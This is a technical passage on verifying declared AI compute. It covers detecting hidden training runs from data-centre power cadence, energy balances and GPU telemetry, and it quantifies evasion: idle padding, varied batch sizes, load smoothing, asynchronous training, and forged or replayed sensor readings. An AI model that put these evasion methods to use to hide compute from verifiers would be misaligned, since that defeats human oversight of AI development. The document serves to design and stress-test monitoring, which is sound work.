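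The large run repeats its cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. It spends 55% to 80% of each cycle computing, then its power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. Ko and Zhu's model lets individual iterations vary in length by about 10%. Kimpson and colleagues added a slower drift in the cycle rate, because an overheated chip or a congested network can slow a real run for tens of seconds to hours.

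Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built one. It represents decode as random fluctuations whose strength changes slowly, and prefill as short pulses at random times. They deliberately made the fluctuations large by treating inference as one big serving system, whereas fluctuations from many independent servers would partly cancel out. But they also designed the simulated inference to have no rhythm. Wang and colleagues recorded inference that did have one, so the simulated false-alarm rate may be too low for some real servers.

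Scaling up a measurement from one chip would not reproduce the power swings of many chips training together. A single A100 in training drew about 370 watts, and its power varied by only a few watts over each cycle because it had no other chips to wait for.

### Following a cadence that drifts

A steady cycle produces a sharp peak in a power spectrum, which shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. When the cadence drifts during a recording, the peak spreads out and is easy to miss. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method called Viterbi tracking from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works as follows:

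1. Cut a five-minute power trace into 36 frames. Each lasts 16 seconds and overlaps the next by half.
2. Calculate the power spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 steps, or bins, between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Compare each bin with the median bin in the same frame.
4. Find the path through the 36 frames that stays on strong bins without jumping around too much.

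The score of the best path is:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. L(kⱼ, j) is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that bin's power to the median power in its frame. The second sum counts how many bins the path moves between frames, and λ is the penalty for each bin moved. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1. "Max" means that V uses the path with the highest total.

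If the training peak is always about 7.4 times as strong as the median, L is 2 in every frame. V is then 2 if the cadence never moves, and (72 − 10) / 36, or about 1.72, if it moves by one bin ten times. An inference trace also has a strongest bin in each frame, but these bins are scattered, so a path that follows them has to jump between bins, which lowers its score. One inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

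There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the algorithm avoids checking them all by keeping only the best path to each of the 23 bins at each frame.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of honest traces would exceed it. The tracker detected every training trace when the cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift they tried. A simpler test that checks for one sharp peak in the whole trace detected 98% with no drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz, and 23% with 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which works only on an almost perfectly regular cycle, never detected more than 3%.

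The hidden run in the chatbot data centre uses only a quarter of the chips, so it does not draw 90% of the power. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the large run's share to as little as 20%, the tracker still raised an alarm every time, but they gave the freed power to small training and fine-tuning runs, not to inference. In a separate test, classifiers caught every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. The estimate of 1.5 megawatts against 100 kilowatts suggests that 5,000 chips would stand out, but neither test covers that case.

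The tracker could also miss large runs with slow iterations. Kim and colleagues' training run took about five seconds per iteration, or 0.2 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searches. A 20-second iteration would not fit in one frame. The verifier could use longer frames and search lower frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who deliberately slowed the iterations would need larger batches, and that the model would eventually learn less per token as batches grew. But some runs iterate slowly for ordinary reasons, so a practical tracker would need the wider range anyway.

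### How fast the meter must be

A meter that takes too few readings can make a fast cycle look like a slow one. Suppose the load repeats 0.9 times a second and the meter takes one reading a second. The first reading falls at the start of a cycle. One second later the load is 0.9 of the way through a cycle, then 0.8 of the way through the next, then 0.7. After ten readings, the load has completed nine full cycles and the sequence starts again. The readings are the same as those from a cycle that repeats every ten seconds:

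cos(2π × 0.9n) = cos(2π × 0.1n) for every whole number n

To show a frequency correctly, a meter must take more than two readings per cycle. Here the meter takes too few, so the 0.9 Hz cadence appears at 0.1 Hz, outside the tracker's range.

Averaging causes a different problem by shrinking or removing power swings. If each reading is the average over one second, a cycle that lasts exactly one second disappears, because every reading includes one complete rise and fall. Averaging over half a second leaves about 64% of that cycle's swing.

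Kimpson and colleagues tested both effects on the tracker:

| Readings per second | Averaging window | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

They conclude that the verifier needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The minimum of two readings a second depends on a quirk of their simulated meter. At that rate, cadences above 1 Hz appear at the wrong frequency, but one that happens to lie within the tracker's range. A meter with a sharp filter against such errors would remove those cadences, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

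Synchrophasors report 30 or 60 times a second, which is easily fast enough for the tracker. The meters that data centres use to manage their own power may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Its monitoring system reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds, which is too slow for the tracker. A verifier would probably have to install a faster meter.

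An even faster meter could record other signs of training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes additional fluctuations at 5 to 30 Hz while the chips compute. The tracker does not use these fluctuations.

### Hiding for five minutes and for a day

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise the cadence, at 46 settings in total. The operator in these tests knew the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. The detector still detected at least 95% of five-minute traces at 43 of the 46 settings. Adding idle time between iterations hid at most 24% of traces, and at that setting training took about 2.6 times as long.

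Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid most of the traces. It made each token less useful for training, although the chips still processed as many tokens per second. Averaging over more text in an iteration makes the gradient more accurate, but with diminishing returns. For the small model that Kimpson and colleagues trained to measure this effect, a standard formula implies that a batch eight times the normal size brings only about 2.3 times as much progress. An operator who mixes very large and very small batches therefore needs more computing to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's errors.

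They tried two versions. The cheaper one was also better at hiding:

| | Costlier version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute traces hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computing for the same loss | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

The last three rows combine the evidence from many five-minute traces. A day contains 288 of them, so a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms a day in an honest building. Kimpson and colleagues instead gave each trace a value p, roughly the share of simulated honest traces that scored at least as high. They converted it to a weight:

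e = 1 / (2√p)

An ordinary trace with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.71, and one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5. The method multiplies the weights as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. In an honest building, most weights are below 1 and keep the product small. If the traces are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the method raised three false alarms.

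Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13%. Of the 26 runs that went undetected for a day, 25 produced so little evidence that the product did not tend to grow. They also had similar cadences. Kimpson and colleagues drew each run's cadence at random, but an operator who knew the detector could choose one that is harder to detect, so 87% may overstate the chance of catching a well-informed operator. A better detector might recover part of the loss. Combining the evidence from every path instead of using only the best one raised the detection rate for the cheaper version from 28% to 36% per trace.

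The overhead could be substantial for a large run. The earlier example of 10^26 operations needed about 178 million A100-hours, and 93% more would bring that to about 344 million. But Kimpson and colleagues measured the overhead on a model with only 30 million parameters, trained on one chip. Adjusting the training settings reduced the overhead to 81%, and a developer with more time to experiment might reduce it further.

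### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker can also mistake ordinary equipment or permitted work for training. Kimpson and colleagues fitted three classifiers that separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on five kinds of load that involved no training, including a power controller that switched regularly, a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, and inference requests that arrived in a regular pattern. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training.

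Prefill servers under steady demand and large batches of offline inference may have a regular power cycle, as training does. A better classifier can't fully solve this problem, because no meter can distinguish two loads with identical power traces.

Some power oscillations come from the hardware. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured had a power-management cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, within the tracker's range. In a large cluster, the cycles of independent cards should mostly cancel out, while the oscillations from synchronous training would not. Other equipment may affect the whole building's power draw. Cheerla describes another Dominion record in which backup power supplies caused an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz for about two hours.

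Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the periodic signals their own instruments produce, and a verifier could make a similar list for the equipment in each building. The verifier would need access to that equipment, and an operator who knew the list might exploit it.

### Smoothing the load for the grid

Grid operators want data centres to eliminate the power swings that the tracker needs. Power swings that repeat at the wrong frequency can make generators or long transmission lines oscillate. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes a 200-megawatt oscillation that a Florida steam turbine produced in 2019. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes and reached New England at 50 megawatts.

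Some utilities now limit how much a facility's power draw can swing. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a US utility, restricts swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts. The 1.5-megawatt swing in the chatbot data centre would comply without smoothing, but the swing from a run on 100,000 similar chips would not.

Meta smooths its power load by running dummy calculations when the chips would otherwise wait. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* also describes dummy workloads, and estimates that their electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at gigawatt scale. That is far cheaper than nearly doubling the computing, so smoothing weakens the conclusion that hiding training must be expensive. It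 also gives the operator an innocent reason for a steady load. Moving the meter closer to the chips wouldn't help, because the chips' own power is steady.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar disguise and report that the tracker detected every run. They tested settings up to complete smoothing, which should leave no cycle to follow, so the tracker may have responded to something else in the simulated load, such as the small background training runs. But Meta's chart shows only that the visible pulses disappeared, and a weaker cycle might remain. Running the tracker on Meta's data would show whether any remaining cycle is strong enough to detect.

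Newer hardware can smooth its power draw. NVIDIA's GB200, for example, can keep a chip's power above a chosen floor of up to 90% of its rated power. When Choukse and colleagues simulated this setting on Microsoft's production trace, energy use rose by 10.5%. The chip's power can still vary by at least 20% of its rating, so some of the cycle may remain.

The GB300's power supplies store energy instead of wasting it. They charge capacitors while the chips wait and discharge them while the chips compute. In a test on a rack that was training a language model, NVIDIA found that they largely eliminated the fluctuations and reduced peak demand by 30%. Each GPU has 65 joules of storage. To flatten a cycle completely, a lossless store would need to hold:

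E = r(1 − r) × D × T

Here D is the drop in power, T is the length of the cycle, and r is the share of the cycle spent computing. For a 300-watt drop, a one-second cycle and r = 0.7, the storage needed is 63 joules, just within the GB300's capacity. A five-second cycle would need 315 joules, so the capacitors could remove only part of the swing.

Larger energy stores can smooth slower power cycles. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that would spread an 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI chose Tesla batteries for its Colossus data centre in Memphis, and Fluence's *Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory Reference Design* lists load smoothing among the uses of its batteries. Microsoft recommends combining energy storage with smoothing on the GPU. Adoption may be uneven, though. An engineering professor told Utility Dive that NVIDIA's power supply was "a moderate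 big deal", but limited to its high-end systems.

A battery, unlike dummy calculations, does not remove the power swings between itself and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm as the training. Either placement works well if the battery serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the storage is inside each rack, as in the GB300, a single meter for the building is no longer enough and the verifier needs many more.

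Efforts to protect the grid could also lead to better power measurements. Choukse and colleagues propose that data centres continuously monitor their power for fluctuations at dangerous frequencies, which requires taking readings as often as the tracker does. A verifier could compare the data centre's readings with those from an independent meter.

### Training out of step

The tracker depends on the chips' power draw rising and falling together. Suppose the 5,000 hidden chips worked in 100 groups of 50, each with its own timing. Each group's power draw would swing by 15 kilowatts, and the combined load would typically vary by about 15 × √100, or 150 kilowatts, instead of 1,500. If the groups also ran at slightly different cadences, they would produce many weak peaks instead of one strong one.

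Chips can update the weights at different times during training, but Choukse and colleagues warn that this can make the model less accurate or training less reliable. They still urge developers to explore less synchronous methods to protect the grid. If those methods improve, ordinary training could become harder to detect even when the operator isn't trying to hide it.

Kimpson and colleagues excluded fully asynchronous training from their main tests. In a smaller test on one run whose cadence drifted and whose timing slipped, their three classifiers detected the run in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. That run still had a single cycle, so the result is little evidence of whether the classifiers would detect a run with many independently timed groups.

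## Does the energy used fit the amount of work declared?

A verifier can add up the electricity used over weeks or months and check whether the declared work accounts for it. This tests how much computing ran rather than what kind, so it doesn't depend on finding a regular pattern in the power readings. Training still uses electricity when its chips work out of step or a battery smooths its power swings, so the check can still be used in those cases.

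### The energy balance

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues divide the energy that a meter records into declared work, hidden work and overhead. Solving their balance for the hidden work gives:

C_h = (E − E₀ − r_d × C_d) / r_h

- E is the measured energy over the whole period.
- E₀ is the overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing, such as leakage current, idle circuits and cooling.
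- C_d is the number of declared operations. For a language model, this is the declared tokens times the operations per token.
- r_d is the average energy per declared operation.
- C_h is the number of hidden operations, and r_h is the average energy each one takes.

Suppose the chatbot data centre uses H100s that each draw 100 watts when idle, 420 when serving and 700 when training. The idle power of all 20,000 chips is 2 megawatts. Serving on 15,000 chips adds 4.8 megawatts, and undeclared training on the other 5,000 adds 3, so a meter on the chips' supply reads 9.8 megawatts. Subtracting the idle power and the power used for the declared chatbot traffic leaves 3 megawatts unexplained. If the 5,000 chips train at half their peak rate for ninety days, they perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the former US reporting threshold.

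The meter measures only E, and the verifier has to estimate the rest. If the declared traffic could have needed 7.8 megawatts instead of 4.8, there is no discrepancy to explain. The overhead is uncertain too. Fadel Argerich and colleagues cite measurements from large online services in which GPUs used between 7% and 65% of their energy while deployed but idle. If the meter is farther from the chips, the verifier has to subtract even more. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports that Google's total energy for serving was about 1.7 times what its active accelerators used.

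The balance also assumes that the declared work really ran. An operator can declare traffic that never existed and use the energy attributed to it for training. Kimpson and colleagues leave this problem to other checks, such as re-running samples of the work.

### Three times the energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can't hide the energy used by training. They conclude that training needs three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because the backward pass adds operations. An operator can shift the extra energy around but can't eliminate it without giving up the weight updates.

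The three-to-one ratio is a good approximation when full training and prefill use the same model on the same chip, since arithmetic speed limits both. But a chip that trains on 1,000 tokens a second performs as many operations as one that reads 3,000 tokens of prompts a second, and it may draw about the same power. The verifier can't tell them apart from average power without knowing how many tokens the chip processed. If an operator trains on 1,000 tokens and declares 1,000 tokens of prompts, the chip will have used more energy than the declared work needs, but declaring 3,000 tokens would remove the mismatch.

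Even energy per token does not reliably distinguish decode from training, because it depends on how many requests the server handles together. An H100 that trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples at half the chip's peak rate and draws 700 watts uses about 0.6 joules per token. Four H100s that generate one answer at a time with that model need about 10 milliseconds per token, so at 300 watts each they use about 12 joules per token, or 20 times as much as training. If the server handled 256 requests together and saved as much energy as Wang and colleagues measured, it would use 0.2 to 0.7 joules per token, close to the figure for training.

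Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training, but the measurements don't show how much energy each token took.

### What changes the energy per token

Yang and Armour measured 86 openly available models on six kinds of hardware, from a desktop GPU to a server with eight H100s. With the same model and settings, energy use on one platform was 0.5 to 2.2 times that on another. Of two models that generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same kind of GPU, one used 23 times as much energy as the other. A declared token count therefore needs to be accompanied by the model and the chip, and even then the energy per token can vary widely.

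Batch size has a large effect on energy use, although most of the savings come before batches get very large. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), increasing the batch from 32 to 256 requests cut a 70-billion-parameter model's energy per token by only about 25%. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens of text roughly tripled the energy per token. Batches can also shrink as shorter answers finish. In Yang and Armour's tests, the late tokens of long answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande (2026) found that arranging when requests arrived could reduce the energy per request by a factor of up to 100.

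A number format with fewer bits usually saves energy. Switching to 8-bit weights cut energy use by about a quarter in Yang and Armour's tests and by about 30% for the largest model in *TokenPowerBench*. But Delavande found savings only when arithmetic limited speed, so the same change might save little during decode.

Clock speed affects the energy per operation because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy grows with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock in their experiments. They estimate that voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of up to (1.1 / 0.9)², or about 1.5.

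Chips of the same model also differ in performance. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports differences of 8% on average, and at most 22%, in five large computing centres. A chip that takes 8% longer at the same power uses 8% more energy. Slow chips tend to stay slow, according to *PAL* (2024), so a verifier could measure each chip once and correct for its speed. Neither paper isolates the effect of age. Dust or a worn fan could make an old chip run hotter and leak more current, and the verifier would then need to measure it again.

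The verifier could instead predict the energy from published specifications. Fadel Argerich and colleagues tried this for GPU models that were new to their software. The median error in average power was up to 3.4% for offline batches and up to 13.5% for live servers. The chatbot is a live service, so the 13.5% figure is the relevant one, and because it is a median, individual predictions can be further off.

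### How much could one A100 hide?

Kimpson and colleagues measured the size of these uncertainties on NVIDIA A100s. They multiplied matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use, and could calculate the exact number of operations in each. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Number format accounted for a factor of 13.5, the values in the matrices for 1.9, and the data's location in memory for only 1.04. If another check confirms that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

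They then measured the chip's overhead, which ranged from 60 to 101 watts after an allowance for sensor error. To find how much energy hidden work uses, they added increasing numbers of operations to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured the rise in energy. An extra 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules. This is less than the lowest average of 0.79 picojoules per operation, because the chip draws its overhead power whether or not it does the extra work.

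Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of an A100's 16-bit capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. An honest operator could need anywhere from 144 to 287 watts for this work, and overhead brings the total to between 204 and 388 watts. If the declared work actually needs only 204 watts in total, the operator can use another 184 watts for hidden work before the total looks suspicious. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 361 trillion hidden operations a second.

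Kimpson and colleagues call the largest amount that the meter can't exclude β, and express it as a share of the chip's peak capacity in the declared format. Here β is 361 / 312, or about 1.16. It can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden operations just fit into the remaining 58% of the time. The general formula is:

β = the smaller of h × (r_max − r_min) / r_h + ΔP₀ / (r_h × F) and (1 − h) × γ

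Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r_max and r_min are the upper and lower limits on its energy per operation. ΔP₀ is the width of the overhead range, F is the chip's peak rate in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster the hidden format runs. More declared work provides more cover for hidden work but leaves less time to run it. The limits set by cover and time meet at 42%, which is the operator's best case.

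The bound of 1.16 is pessimistic because it assumes the most favourable value of every quantity at once, which a real chip may be unable to reach. To find out how much work could be hidden on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs with runs that contained hidden operations but used about the same energy. The most they hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16. But their hidden operations were filler, so the result doesn't show that this much useful training could be hidden from an energy check.

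If the hidden work also uses a 16-bit format, the bound falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider such a format much more likely for training a frontier model. Newer chips can train in 8-bit floating point, which the A100 doesn't support, so hidden training on them may not use a 16-bit format.

### Re-running the declared work

The bound falls further if the verifier runs the declared work on trusted chips, with the same data, and measures the energy it uses. The table shows the largest amount of hidden computing that the verifier can't rule out. From the third row on, each row keeps the conditions of the row before it.

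| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Re-running the work, without knowing the operator's clock speed | About 1 |
| Re-running the work, knowing the clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the transformer layers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

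Re-running the declared workload doesn't help much on its own, because the operator's chip may have run at a different clock speed and voltage. Kimpson and colleagues say that no deployable method lets a verifier observe the clock, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

The figure of 0.34 also depends on how closely the two parties' chips match in energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Their measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which supports that assumption for chips of the same model. They did not test other models, firmware or cooling. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different makers, β rises to about 0.54.

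The drop to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work. The operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on real text. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, but they don't claim that all useful computing uses this much energy.

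Efficient training might use less energy per operation. An A100 that trains at half its peak rate and draws 400 watts, including 80 watts of overhead, uses about 2.1 picojoules per operation excluding that overhead. Putting this figure into the paper's formula raises β from 0.071 to about 0.09.

The hidden training in the chatbot data centre uses a quarter of the chips at half their peak rate, or 12.5% of total capacity. If the A100 bounds applied to the whole building, re-running the declared work could not rule out this training in the worst case, because 12.5% is below the bound of 34%. Adding a realistic estimate of the energy that training uses could rule it out. However, Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the bound to many chips, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among them.

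### Errors in the chip's power sensor

Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. They allowed for an error of 5%, based on NVIDIA's figure for the power readings of much older chips.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked the power readings of those in their laboratory against an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy as within 5 watts, but the error grew with the power drawn. It was mostly within 5% of that power, so it could reach 35 watts on a 700-watt chip.

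Timing causes a different error, because the instantaneous power reading of an A100 or H100 covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100, its energy readings varied with a standard deviation of up to 30%, depending on which part of the cycle the sensor sampled. Adding brief pauses to shift the timing cut this to below 5%. Over ninety days of ordinary work, such errors should largely average out. An error in the sensor's scale won't, but reported power was almost perfectly linear in true power for each GPU, so a verifier could compare each chip's readings with those of a trusted meter and correct them.

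Later tests found that how the sensor is read also matters. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) compared an H100's readings with those of a calibrated meter while the chip trained image classifiers. Readings collected through NVIDIA's command-line tool had a correlation of 0.64 with the meter over single passes through the training data, each about 12 seconds long, and 0.99 over whole runs. Readings taken directly through NVML reached 0.99 even for single passes. These correlations don't rule out a consistent error, since a sensor that always reads 5% low would still correlate perfectly.

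Short tests can avoid some timing problems by using the chip's running total of energy instead of adding up power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) takes this approach because power readings averaged over a second can't resolve short stretches of decode. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVML agreed reasonably well with an external sensor on a workstation card but missed brief drops in power.

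Even perfect GPU readings would not account for all of a server's power use. In Kocher and colleagues' four-GPU server, components not covered by any internal sensor drew 783 watts, rising to 941 watts under heavy processor and memory load. A verifier who subtracts a fixed overhead from an outside meter's reading could therefore be wrong by 158 watts per server.

### Five percent of 100,000 chips

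A small percentage error can cover a large training run if the operator has enough chips. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each, or 70 megawatts in total. An uncertainty of 5% is 3.5 megawatts, the power of 5,000 chips. If those chips train at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, then over ninety days (7.776 million seconds) they perform:

5,000 × 494.5 × 10^12 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations

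This equals the hidden run in the chatbot data centre, but it is now only a twentieth of the total. It is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 46 trillion tokens. The table applies the same assumptions to other uncertainties:

| Uncertainty in energy | Equivalent number of chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 13.5% | 13,500 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
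| 26% | 26,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

An operator could hide a run of 10^26 operations within ninety days only if the check's uncertainty were at least 26%. If the uncertainty were 5%, hiding the run would take about 15 months.

The margin could be larger than the example suggests. If honest energy use can be 5% above or below the estimate, an operator whose true use is at the bottom of that range could add hidden work that uses 10% of the estimate and still stay within it. Hidden work on chips that would otherwise be idle also needs less extra power, because the verifier has already allowed for their overhead. If that overhead is 100 watts per chip, 3.5 megawatts could run training on about 5,800 chips instead of 5,000.

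Errors in individual sensors matter much less if they are independent. If each of the 100,000 sensors is typically wrong by 5%, the high and low readings partly cancel, and the error in the total is about 0.016% (5% / √100,000), or the energy used by 16 chips. Yang and colleagues caution that the errors aren't guaranteed to cancel. A 5% error that affects every chip in the same direction, such as a wrong estimate of the energy per declared token, stays at 5% however many chips the operator has.

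## How hard is a coherent false stream of readings to fabricate?

A sensor that always reads 5% low still measures the chip's real power, but an operator could instead send the verifier readings that don't come from the chip's work at all. These false readings have to fit together, because a chip's power, clock speed, memory traffic and temperature depend on one another. A verifier can test for this, but a good enough forgery will pass.

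### Disguise and falsification

In disguised training, the operator alters the training program so that its power and memory use resemble those of permitted work, and the readings are true. In falsified telemetry, the operator runs the training unaltered but sends the verifier invented readings or a replay of readings from earlier permitted work.

Disguising a training run slows it for as long as it lasts, by 28% to 69% with Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises. Falsifying the telemetry doesn't have to slow it at all. The operator has to gain control of the reporting path, write the software and keep the people involved quiet, but most of this effort barely grows with the number of chips. Generating the readings takes almost no computing, because nine readings a second from each of 20,000 chips come to 180,000 numbers a second, or less than a megabyte.

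More examples can help a classifier recognize disguised training, but not falsified readings. Even a perfect classifier will label a recording of genuine inference as inference while the chip is doing something else.

### Who could change what?

How much someone can falsify depends on which parts of the machine they control.

| Who | What they could change | What they could not change |
|---|---|---|
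| Cloud customer | Their own programs | Readings that the cloud company collects |
| Operator with full control of the software | Any reading between the chip and the verifier | What the chip's sensors measure |
| Attacker who can alter firmware or sensors | Readings before they leave the chip | The current that the chip really draws |

A cloud customer can usually disguise training but can't falsify the cloud company's readings. A customer who rents a whole machine and installs their own operating system may have much more control, in which case they resemble an operator.

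The operator controls the driver that fetches the readings and the program that forwards them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) states that anyone with privileged access to the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in log sealed against tampering. If the classifier also runs on the operator's machines, the operator could leave the readings alone and replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

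NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which is meant to keep a machine's owner from reading the work on its GPUs, gives basic telemetry some protection. But Monfared and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee control of the firmware or a full account of how the chip's resources are used. They also cite researchers who broke the protection at low cost.

NVIDIA signs the firmware, the software built into the chip, so an attacker who wanted to alter it would need a flaw in the signature check, a stolen key or some way of changing the hardware. False readings would then start inside the chip and could carry a genuine signature. Tampering with a sensor has much the same effect, because unaltered firmware would report the false measurement. Such attacks would be difficult for a company that wants to hide one training run, but Scher and Thiergart plan for violators with the resources of a state.

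### Power, clock speed and memory traffic

Most of a busy chip's power goes into switching its circuits on and off. This dynamic power is roughly:

P = a × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock speed, V is the voltage, C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, and a is the share of them that switch in a typical clock cycle. Voltage usually falls when the clock slows, so power falls faster than clock speed.

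Suppose a chip running at 1,980 MHz and 1.0 volt draws 600 watts of dynamic power, plus 100 watts that don't depend on the work. If the clock drops to 1,400 MHz and the voltage to 0.8 volts, the dynamic power falls to 600 × (1,400 / 1,980) × 0.8², or about 272 watts. The total is then about 372 watts. A stream that reported 1,400 MHz and 650 watts for the same work would look wrong.

*ETCInfer* (2026), a system for scheduling inference in data centres, takes measurements on each type of GPU and then uses a physical model of this kind to estimate a GPU's power from its clock speed. A verifier would need similar measurements, because the nine NVML readings don't include voltage.

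The formula is more useful for ruling out high power than low power. If most of the circuits are idle, a is small, and the chip can run at full clock speed while drawing very little power. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA L40S running a program that imitated a cryptocurrency miner kept its clocks at their maximum but drew only 87 watts, a quarter of what it drew during training.

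Moving data takes energy, so memory traffic sets a minimum for power. Suppose moving one bit takes 5 picojoules. An H100 reading its memory at the full 3.35 terabytes a second would then use about 134 watts for those reads, so a stream that showed this much traffic at a total of 120 watts would have to be false. However, NVML's memory utilization measures the share of time the memory is in use, not the number of bytes moved. A reading of 100% could mean much lighter traffic, so the verifier can't calculate a firm minimum from it.

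Utilization narrows the range even less. On the L40S, training drew 349 watts. A program that repeatedly accessed the same rows of memory to corrupt neighbouring ones drew 237 watts, because memory bandwidth limited it. Both showed 100% utilization. A forger who reported 100% utilization could therefore report almost any power between those two figures without the two readings contradicting each other.

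### Temperature follows power

Temperature is harder to invent because it depends on what the chip was doing earlier. The simplest model treats the chip and its heat sink as one object that gains heat from the electricity and loses it to the cooling air:

C_th × dT/dt = P − (T − T_a) / R_th

T is the chip's temperature and T_a is the air temperature. The heat capacity C_th is the energy needed to warm the chip and heat sink by one degree, and the thermal resistance R_th is the number of degrees above air temperature at which they settle, per watt of power.

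Take a heat capacity of 400 joules per degree, a thermal resistance of 0.05 degrees per watt and air at 30 °C. At a steady 300 watts, the chip settles at 30 + 0.05 × 300, or 45 °C. At 700 watts it settles at 65 °C. If the power jumps from 300 to 700 watts, the temperature t seconds later is:

T(t) = 65 − 20 × e^(−t / 20)

The 20 in the exponent is the time constant, R_th × C_th = 0.05 × 400 = 20 seconds.

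| Time after the jump in power | Temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 45.0 °C |
| 1 second | 46.0 °C |
| 10 seconds | 52.9 °C |
| 20 seconds | 57.6 °C |
| 60 seconds | 64.0 °C |
| Several minutes | 65.0 °C |

The model would expose a forgery in which the temperature rose by 20 degrees in the same second that the power jumped, or stayed at 45 °C for several minutes at 700 watts.

The verifier can also use the equation in reverse to estimate power from temperature. With these values, a one-degree error in a steady temperature changes the estimate by 20 watts, while a one-degree error in the temperature rise over one second changes it by 400 watts. NVML reports whole degrees, so the check works only on averages over a minute or so and can't confirm the second-by-second power pattern that a classifier uses.

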